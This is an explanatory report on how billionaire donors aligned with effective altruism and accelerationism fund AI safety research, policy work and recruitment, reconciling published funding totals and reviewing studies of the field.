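# How Billionaire-Funded Philosophy Movements Influence AI Policy and Public Debate

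## The movements, their donors and what counts as influence

Since about 2010, a small number of people who made fortunes in technology have spent some of their money promoting ideas about artificial intelligence. They have paid for university research, think tanks, fellowships in government, journalism and election campaigns. Much of this funding reflects one of two philosophies. Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good. Many of its members have come to think that keeping AI from wiping out humanity is one of the best ways to use them. Accelerationism is the view that faster technological progress is the main source of human good and that slowing AI does harm.

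The two camps clashed publicly in September 2026. Several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with links to the movement. Sacks's complaint is about influence, and critics of the accelerationists make a similar one about the money behind that camp.

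### Effective altruism and longtermism

In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He argued that people with money to spare have the same duty towards a child dying of a preventable disease on another continent. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, credits the thought experiment with helping to inspire the Oxford students who started effective altruism.

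Toby Ord calculated that a charity could cure someone of blindness for about £24, so a professor who went on living like a student could pay to cure some 42,000 people over a lifetime, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. In November 2009, Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. By March 2022 it had more than 7,000 members from 95 countries, according to the University of Oxford (2022).

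The effective altruism movement got its name almost by accident in December 2011, when a group of about 17 people voted to call a new umbrella charity the "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that the centre was meant to be a legal shell with no public presence, and that the phrase seemed too abstract to catch on.

At first the movement focused mostly on global poverty. But if distance in space does not weaken a duty to help, distance in time may not either. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defend a stronger version, that what matters most about anything we do now is its effect on the far future, as Thornley explains in *Summary*, a digest of their paper. Many effective altruists don't go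 that far. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that equating the movement with AI safety would be false and that global health still gets much more of the money.

### The argument for putting extinction first

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, an article of 2013, worked out what reducing such a risk might be worth. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life or, at a hundred years each, 10^16 lives. Now suppose somebody lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million. Multiply the two:

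10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

So this minute change saves, in expectation, 100 million people.

According to figures Singer cites from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, $1.4 billion directed to charities providing malaria nets and similar aid should save over 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,100 a life. At that rate, a million dollars saves about 240 people. To do as much good by preventing extinction, the same million would need to lower the chance of it by about one in 40 trillion. Nobody could detect a change that small, but on these numbers almost any grant that reduces the risk at all would do more good than the same money spent on malaria nets.

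Bostrom lists several simplifying assumptions, including that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if the person would otherwise never have existed. People dispute these, but the weakest premise is probably the empirical one behind the figure of 10^16, that humanity will survive for something like a billion years if it gets through the present danger.

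The philosopher David Thorstad asked what follows if the danger persists. Even if every century is better than the last by a fixed amount, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth only *fv*/*r*, where *r* is the chance of extinction in each century and *v* is the value of the present century. Thorstad explained this formula on the Uehiro blog. If the risk is 20% a century, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth five times the value of the present century, or about five billion lives with Bostrom's billion people at a time. The one-in-100-million reduction then saves about 250 people, roughly as many as a million dollars of ordinary aid, rather than 100 million.

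Harris points out an awkward consequence of this in *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper: the case for reducing existential risk gets stronger as the risk gets lower. Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Anyone who agrees and also wants to multiply by 10^16 has to believe that the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Many longtermists do believe this and may be right, but they are forecasting risk over ten million centuries.

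These movements focus on AI partly because Bostrom expected the largest risks to come from future technologies, including machine intelligence. Effective altruists also favour problems that are important, neglected and open to progress, and ten years ago very few people worked on AI safety. Concern about AI does not depend on longtermism. About eight billion people are alive now, so cutting the chance of losing them all by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. This report therefore uses "safety donors" for donors who fund work on catastrophic or existential risk from AI, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists.

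### Accelerationism

Accelerationists start from the harm of delaying technology. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* started there too, with how many happy lives humanity forgoes by developing technology late. Bostrom concluded that safety mattered more than speed because extinction forfeits everything. For a certain kind of utilitarian, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this line and disputes it on longtermist grounds. Accelerationists take the harm of delay as seriously as Bostrom did but think the extinction scenarios are far-fetched.

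The best-known statement of the view is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay of about 5,200 words that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted in October 2023. According to VentureBeat's summary, its central claim is that technology is the solution to most, if not all, of the world's problems, and that free markets drive it. Around the same time, a looser online movement was using the name "effective accelerationism", or "e/acc", a play on effective altruism.

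The argument also works with simple numbers. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, through better medicine and safer roads, then each year of delay means six million more deaths, among people alive today rather than in the distant future.

The weak premise here is that a delay changes only speed. If an extra year of care lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million of today's eight billion people in expectation, more than the six million lives lost to the delay. The gains and losses would be equal at a reduction of about 0.075 of a percentage point. Nobody can measure the effect of a year's care on extinction risk nearly that precisely, which partly explains why intelligent people disagree so confidently.

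Accelerationism also has a more practical strand, whose arguments a donor can accept without expecting a utopia. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the number one threat to start-ups, which they presented as crucial to American technological supremacy. The Trump administration similarly objects to the safety camp on the grounds that caution would put the United States at risk of falling behind China.

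### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist, have supplied most of the money given away by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Neither is easy to label as an effective altruist. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation's founders as sympathetic to effective altruism, and Coefficient Giving told the movement's online forum that the new name did not change its relationship with the movement. Yet Moskovitz, writing on the same forum, treats the community as something separate that sets its own norms, and says of his own role, "I can control whether I fuel it."

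Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gave a keynote at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. But the cause he has organised around is existential risk, and he co-founded a Cambridge research centre on it. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, openly embraced effective altruism and was its most famous donor until FTX collapsed in 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

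Elon Musk is harder to place. He gave early money to AI safety research and in 2022 called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy, but he did not take up the movement's name. His company SpaceX has since sold shares to the public partly on the promise of artificial general intelligence, an AI that would surpass human intellect. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) put Musk's fortune at more than $900 billion.

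Andreessen gladly accepts the techno-optimist label. On the web page for a podcast about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, his firm Andreessen Horowitz invites listeners to join "this Techno-Optimist movement". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts the word but rejects much of what Andreessen means by it. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) contrasts the accelerationist view, that dangers lie behind us and utopia ahead, with the view that several paths lie ahead, some good and some bad, and that pursuing profit alone will not lead to the right one. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, spoke at the same 2013 summit as Tallinn and later became a fierce critic of people who want to slow technology down. He has adopted neither movement's name.

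It is better to classify donors by what they fund than by how they describe themselves, because the effective altruist label has become a liability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a key figure in the movement's early days, eNCA notes, and now keeps his distance from it. Accelerationist donors are therefore the donors and investors who fund opposition to AI regulation in the name of progress, and the same person can be a safety donor in one decade and something else in the next. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) contends that the Silicon Valley elite "went all in" on effective altruism because it justified their wealth, but that is too simple a description of these eight people.

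### Access, attention and outcome

People who say that a donor "influences" AI policy may be referring to access, attention or outcomes. Access means direct contact with policymakers, as when a grantee briefs a minister or a fellow on a donor's stipend works in a senator's office. Attention means what officials and the public talk about, and influencing it is called agenda-setting. Outcomes are what governments decide, such as laws, vetoes or budgets.

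A movement can attract attention without changing policy. In September 2026, the risk of extinction from AI was widely discussed. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were warning about the technology, and President Trump was talking about it too. But Trump said, "The whole thing is a hoax", and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that he quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown. A list of meetings or headlines would have given a very misleading idea of who was winning.

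Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money, so a favourable outcome alone doesn't show that the money produced it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, claimed such influence in 2024, saying that without the organisation's AI grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" (quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice*, 2025). Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom eNCA quotes from an effective altruism conference, went much further, saying that without the AI safety pioneers "nobody" would take the issue very seriously even today.

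Berger's claim about timing is plausible. Brandes's claim about whether the outcome would have happened at all is hard to believe, given how much attention ChatGPT drew to AI by itself. But both speakers support the cause, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Washington without the grants, so the evidence has to be indirect. It could include what officials thought before they met any grantee, or whether another funder was ready to pay.

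### Selection and direction

A donor can influence debate by choosing people who already agree (selection) or by telling people what to say (direction). Suppose ten analysts study AI. Five of them think the largest AI models should need a government licence, and five disagree. A donor who favours licensing sets up a think tank, the Harbour Institute, and hires the five who agree. They now write about AI full time, while the other five fit it in around their teaching. A year later a parliamentary committee calls five witnesses, and four come from Harbour. Nobody at Harbour has changed their mind and the donor has never asked to see a draft, but through selection alone the committee has heard a four-to-one majority for a policy on which the field is evenly split.

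Suppose a Harbour analyst drafts a paper concluding that licences would mainly protect big companies, and the donor's representative asks her to drop the conclusion before the grant comes up for renewal. This is direction, and it tends to leave evidence in drafts and emails. Selection leaves much less evidence, and the analysts can truthfully say that nobody tells them what to write. In a less clear case between the two, the analyst hears nothing from the donor but shelves the paper anyway because she wants to keep her job.

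The early history of effective altruism involved at least some selection by funders of people who already agreed with them. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 54% of respondents already supported work on the far future, AI risk or existential risk, according to the EA Forum's history. Open Philanthropy was only then beginning to put more money into such work, so it cannot have persuaded most of those people to support it. Its later grants may well have determined which of them could make a career of the work.

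The effect of selecting people depends on what they would otherwise have done. The donor changed very little if another foundation would have hired the Harbour five a month later. But if they would have gone to work for banks, the donor changed what the committee heard, even without changing what anyone wrote.

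## How much money has been given, and why the totals disagree

By a rough estimate, donors had given $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion for work on the risks of AI by the end of 2025, and Coefficient Giving expected to commit another $1 billion in 2026. Published totals range from $336 million to $43 billion, mostly because people count different things. This section therefore starts with individual gifts, some of which appear in tax filings.

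### The early gifts

The first big donation went to the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. In January 2015, the institute announced that Elon Musk was donating $10 million (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), about $6 million of it was for a first round of research grants, and Musk's terms spread that sum over three years at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy, then still a project within GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

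ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a compilation of the charity's tax returns, lists contributions of only $2.1 million in 2015 and about $12.8 million from 2015 to 2019. The five-year total is large enough to include both Musk's full $10 million and Open Philanthropy's grant, but it doesn't prove that Musk paid all of it, since the figures don't separate donors.

Tallinn has given more steadily, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund distributed about $24 million in 2024, including some $20 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a reference page that compares the main funders. The fund recommends grants, which Tallinn or another donor then makes, so totals for the fund may count recommendations rather than payments.

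Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute was far larger, and much harder to value because it came in cryptocurrency. The institute recorded contributions of $670.5 million that year, up from $482,000 in 2020. It then lost $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021 and another $90.0 million in 2022, which leaves at most $457 million. Its net assets fell by a further $61 million in 2022 that its reported revenue and expenses do not explain, so the usable sum may have been nearer $400 million. The institute did book $670 million, but about a third of it, and perhaps more, was never available to spend.

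The institute's expenses then rose from $16.1 million in 2021 to $379.0 million in 2022. Most of the 2022 total was probably a transfer to sister organisations rather than grants to researchers and campaigners. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, but the institute had total assets of only $11.8 million at the end of 2022, so the endowment must be held elsewhere.

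The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity whose board includes the institute's executive director. If that money began as Buterin's gift, the institute counted the same dollars as an expense twice, first when it transferred them to the foundation and again when it got them back and spent them.

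Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, the shortest-lived of these funders, in February 2022 to support longtermist projects, including work on AI and pandemics. By September, the fund had announced about $160 million in grants and investments. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Recipients therefore got at most about $160 million, only part of it for AI, and the bankruptcy estate later tried to recover some of the money they had received.

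### Coefficient Giving year by year

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015 and has published two sets of recent figures that look contradictory. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives totals for technical AI safety alone, meaning research on making AI systems reliable and controllable. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also includes security and "fieldbuilding", which means training and recruiting people.

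| Year | Technical AI safety alone | With security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | over $1 billion (forecast) |

Giving roughly doubled in 2025 on the wider definition and more than tripled on the narrower one. Comparing the narrower 2024 figure with the wider 2025 figure would incorrectly show a nearly eightfold rise. Neither definition explicitly includes grants for policy work, so the true total for AI may be higher.

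The figure for 2026 needs the most care because it is a forecast of commitments rather than payments. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone. Its large recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Much of the money Coefficient Giving commits in 2026 will reach grantees in 2027 or later.

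In March 2026, Berger wrote in the Coefficient Giving letter that the organisation's AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead. A few months later, Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

Some of this money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2025, other donors supplied over $200 million, or about a fifth, of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes. Critics who treat its budget as the couple's own spending are mostly right, but the couple's share is falling each year.

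### Reconciling the totals

The lowest figure is Longterm Wiki's $336 million for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2014. The same page lists this as 12% of all the organisation's grants and gives their total as more than $4 billion by June 2025. But 12% of $4 billion is $480 million. Since $336 million is 12% of $2.8 billion, the figure probably dates from when the organisation had given away about that much, perhaps in 2023, and remained in use after the other figures were updated.

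If the count does stop at the end of 2023, the organisation's own figures bring it up to date, in millions of dollars:

336 + 168 + 351 = 855

Coefficient Giving had committed about $855 million to AI work by the end of 2025. The low figure fits an argument, repeated by Longterm Wiki, that safety work is badly underfunded compared with the industry it studies, but the figure seems more likely to be out of date than deliberately low.

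In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture and a persistent critic of AI "doom", published a much larger total of $2.879 billion for the whole field, including $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving. Her earlier count of more than $1 billion had already reached the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured rather than organic. Her sums are worth checking because a larger total makes that argument sound stronger, but this is not a reason to dismiss them.

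The $2.034 billion must include money that Coefficient Giving had not yet committed when 2026 began. Its own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million, so without 2026 it would need to have given $1.5 billion to AI before 2024, more than four times the Longterm Wiki count. If the total includes the $1 billion forecast for 2026, that leaves $515 million for the years before 2024, which is still high but believable if her definition includes policy grants.

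Her figure for the Future of Life Institute probably counts some money twice. It matches the institute's total expenses from 2014 to 2025, which were $486.2 million. That total includes $379.0 million from 2022, most of which probably went to sister organisations, and the 2025 spending that one of those organisations paid for. Excluding 2022, the institute spent about $107 million.

Removing the 2026 forecast and the institute's 2022 expenses from Weiss-Blatt's total gives, in millions of dollars:

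2,879 − 1,000 − 379 = 1,500

This removes slightly too much, because some of the 2022 money must have paid for real work, but it is a fair upper estimate of what donors had given by the end of 2025.

Another way to estimate the total is to add up what each funder has given. Coefficient Giving accounts for $855 million and the Future of Life Institute for $107 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund dates from 2019, and seven years at its 2024 rate of $20 million would add $140 million, bringing the total to about $1.1 billion. The FTX Future Fund might add as much as $160 million, though probably much less, and smaller donors would add some too. But adding up funders can count the same money twice, because some of it passes through two of them before reaching a researcher. For example, Coefficient Giving has provided about half the budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small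 grants to individuals.

The two methods give totals of $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The least reliable figure in either is the $336 million for the years before 2024, but an error of $100 million there would be small compared with the differences between the published totals.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gets the figure in its title by adding $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion pledged. The report was circulating by the start of May 2026. The group makes its interest unusually plain in the summary, where it warns of a threat to "Republican electoral prospects in 2026" and asks for aggressive federal pre-emption, meaning a national rule that would override the states' own AI laws.

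Coefficient Giving's grants to every cause it supports, including malaria treatment, vaccines, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing, make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion Bull Moose total. If its AI grants came to about $855 million, then about $3 billion, or half of the total, went to causes unrelated to AI. The report also includes political donations and donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, who are not mainly known for funding AI safety.

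Much of the $37.8 billion appears to rest on a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their shares, which KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* also describes. None of the total is money already spent. The promise's value changes with the share price, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety rather than to other causes such as medicine.

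People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the number. The *New York Post* introduced the Bull Moose figures as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on a technology blog, called the article "deceptive even for them". That seems fair about the $5.9 billion, because readers would not guess from the article that a large part of the money went to things like mosquito nets.

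The last total is the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given to all causes. Semafor reported the figure in September 2026, and TNW says it covers giving since 2014. It measures the same thing as Bull Moose's $3.9 billion, but at a later date. The organisation had passed $4 billion by June 2025, gave perhaps another half a billion in the rest of that year, and was on track for about $2 billion in 2026. That adds up to roughly $6.5 billion, which is close enough to $7 billion given how loosely the sources round.

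### Compared with the industry

Whether a billion dollars or so is a lot depends on the comparison. Longterm Wiki compares about $100 million a year in philanthropic funding for AI safety with about $24 billion invested in generative AI in 2023, or 240 times as much. If safety donors give $1 billion in 2026, the 2023 investment would be only 24 times that amount, but investment has also grown a great deal since 2023. AI companies also pay for safety research, and the same page estimates their combined safety budgets at over $500 million.

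The donors' spending looks much larger when compared with corporate lobbying. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all issues, and OpenAI reported less than $2 million. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for AI that year was more than six times the two companies' combined total.

Both comparisons set different kinds of spending against each other. Investors' billions mostly buy chips, buildings and engineers, and much of the philanthropic money pays for laboratory research rather than efforts to influence legislators. In 2025, $157 million of Coefficient Giving's $351 million went to technical safety. The $5.8 million that the Future of Life Institute spent on media and outreach that year is more comparable to a lobbying budget, and is about a quarter of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024. Companies also spend on politics in other ways. The writer Molly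 White has documented more than $400 million in political contributions from AI and cryptocurrency companies and their executives in the current election cycle.

### The reply about global health

Effective altruists often respond to talk of an AI funding machine by pointing out, as Robinson does, that global health gets much more of the movement's money. For most of Coefficient Giving's history, AI clearly received a minority of its money. The $855 million for AI is about a fifth of the roughly $4.5 billion it had given to all causes by the end of 2025, although the rest went to farm animals and housing as well as health.

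However, AI's share has been rising, and it reached about a third of the total in 2025. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced in July that Coefficient Giving had committed $1 billion for 2026 to the charities GiveWell recommends. That is about the same as the forecast for AI. Health also gets money by other routes, such as medical research, so it may well have stayed ahead in 2026, but "much more" is hard to defend for that year.

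The pledges for later years favour health again. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces funding that brings the three-year commitment to $4.5 billion. But commitments to health, like commitments to AI, are not payments. By 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded grants worth $373.4 million on GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, little more than a third of the $1 billion it had set aside for the year.

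The reply works against claims that effective altruism is a front for AI regulation or that malaria nets count as AI lobbying. It is much weaker against concerns about influence, because a donor's power over a field depends on how much of that field's money the donor supplies. Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient Giving's share of outside funding for AI safety at around 60%. A researcher who loses a Coefficient Giving grant has few other places to apply, however much the donor spends on malaria.

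## How grants built a research field

Twenty-five years ago, hardly anyone had a paid job studying whether a highly capable AI might escape human control. By September 2025, about 1,100 people at more than 100 organisations worked full-time on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from doing serious harm. Donors concerned about AI safety fund many of these organisations, as well as the clubs, courses and websites through which their staff discovered the field.

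### From an old worry to paid research

Two essays raised the worry that machines could escape human control in the 1960s, long before donors funded work on it, but neither led to a research field. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that increasingly capable machines were bringing closer a catastrophe in which they dominate people, as Wang recounts in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still cleverer ones. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

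Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both institutes are older than effective altruism. But until quite recently most academics dismissed such work as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, puts it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

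Large gifts helped make the subject respectable. In January 2015, the month Musk donated $10 million, researchers met in Puerto Rico for a conference that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark event. In August 2016, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Russell had already built his reputation without the donors' help, and doctoral students could now work on the problem in a leading computer science department. After another conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, several thousand AI researchers signed principles for developing the technology safely.

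### How a student enters the field

Institutes need staff, and donors pay to find and train them. In 2015, somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* during his first week at university. He went on to a doctorate in machine learning, and in 2022 he got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to do safety research on the side. The next year he joined MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and then founded Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception. Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund.

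Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* tells several stories of how people entered the field. In one, a Harvard student called Gabe received a book about existential risk in his first year and joined a weekly discussion in a dining hall. He then attended a workshop and a technical bootcamp, applied for an internship at Redwood Research, ran the student group himself and eventually joined OpenAI. Max Nadeau went from a weekend retreat to teaching at Redwood's bootcamp, then interned there, and now helps choose Coefficient Giving's technical grants.

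Funders also support people who are already established. *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) describes an Open Philanthropy programme for people who want to change careers. The FTX Future Fund paid universities to release some computer science professors from teaching for a term. Other people go into government through policy fellowships or after working at a company. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

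Asya works on Coefficient Giving's "capacity-building" team, which funds much of this path. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving spent on technical research. Its grantees include 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 leaders of AI safety organisations named the best ways to prepare for a job. BlueDot's courses came first and MATS third, so 80,000 Hours was directing readers to training that Coefficient Giving also funds.

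The usual argument for these grants is the "multiplier effect". Suppose a researcher with 40 working years left spends one of them persuading an equally able friend to join the field. The field loses one year of work and gains 40. If there was a 90% chance that the friend would have joined anyway, the expected gain is only four years, but that is still more than the year spent. The field breaks even when the chance is 97.5%. Recruitment can therefore be an excellent use of a donor's money even if nearly all the recruits would have joined without it.

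In 2023, the team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. Yudkowsky's writing, which did not depend on a grant programme to reach readers, got 11%.

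This is good evidence that the programmes reach the people who end up in the field, but weaker evidence that they changed anyone's direction, because the team did not survey people who went to the same meetings and chose other careers. The money helped one grantmaker whom Asya quotes start sooner. They had a career grant from Coefficient Giving and a fellowship, and found both very important, but "probably would've eventually found [their] way into AI governance work regardless".

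Applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the program is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the whole field a year earlier. The field has too few senior researchers to supervise them all.

### The First Monday study

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University did a qualitative study of how this community recruits people and produces its ideas. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed says in *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink that the team began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund had paid. They traced the books these people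 read, the subjects they had studied and the institutions they worked for, and observed how the community behaved online.

Ahmed's team describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four sites where it produces knowledge: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Community-building covers web forums, of which LessWrong is the best known, and career advice. 80,000 Hours, for example, ranks problems by effective altruism's usual criteria and lists jobs to match. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI. The research papers often go online without peer review. Open Philanthropy ran one of the prize competitions, the AI Worldviews Contest, in 2023, with a prize of $75,000.

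The paper's main claim is that these activities reinforce one another. A forecast that human-level AI is ten years away makes a change of career look urgent. A reader goes to a careers website, takes a course and posts research on a forum, where forecasters read it and revise their dates. Prizes draw in outsiders who would not otherwise have written about the subject. According to Princeton SPIA's *CITP Seminar* announcement of a talk on the research, members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which "ensures their continued input" into the global debate.

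The study convincingly explains how the parts fit together, much of which a survey would probably have missed. For example, Ahmed told the journalist Justin Hendrix in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some professors had treated FTX money as just another grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed also said that forum users had advised each other not to mention links to effective altruism.

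But the study cannot show how much of the field exists because of the money. A sample drawn from a list of grantees includes only people who received grants. To measure the effect, researchers would need a comparison group, such as applicants the Future Fund narrowly rejected, and would need to track what those people did next. Observing a forum also cannot show whether its members changed their minds there or joined because they already agreed.

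Jenna Burrell, one of the special issue's editors, told Hendrix that it collected papers that had struggled to get published and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. This unusual process is a little awkward for a critique of a close-knit community that checks its own research, but it doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Two fields that rarely write together

Other researchers study the harm that AI does now, such as hiring software that discriminates against women. People usually call this field AI ethics, and some of its members argue that talk of existential risk draws attention away from such harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are.

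Researchers collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model then discarded the irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety papers, and the 2,959 that scored 0 counted as pure ethics papers. The other 609, fewer than one in ten, matched keywords from both lists.

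Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked those who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. The figure would be about 50% if two camps of this size chose co-authors at random.

The 83.1% figure is also less stark than it sounds, because 51% of the authors in the network were "mixed", with keywords from both lists in their work. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller left these mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a camp. The figure is therefore best read as measuring the gap between specialists.

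The paper also concludes that a handful of people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from a few researchers writing with a great many others. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, against 21.5% with random labels, which is better evidence that the fields are separate.

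Donor money may have widened the gap, since workshops and fellowships for safety researchers mostly introduce them to each other. However, the study has no data on funding, and the two groups also come from different disciplines. They also disagree on what "safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the obvious definition, preventing or reducing the harm that AI systems cause, would cover most of AI ethics too, but conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk.

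### Would the field exist without the money?

Ahmed argued on Overthink that AI safety would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. The collapse of FTX offers a rough test. Ahmed recalls asking the co-authors in 2022 why the study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later. FTX, the community's most lavish new funder, then went bankrupt, yet by 2024 the community was bigger than ever. The field evidently did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money, but it may still have depended on Coefficient Giving, which kept funding it.

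At the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 9 of the papers accepted in 2019 were about AI safety, or 0.3%. In 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS, 999 were, or 8.3%. Of the 9 papers in 2019, 5 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text did, or about 16%. These counts are approximate because a language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The 16% is also a minimum, since an author who once took a donor's course has no reason to mention it.

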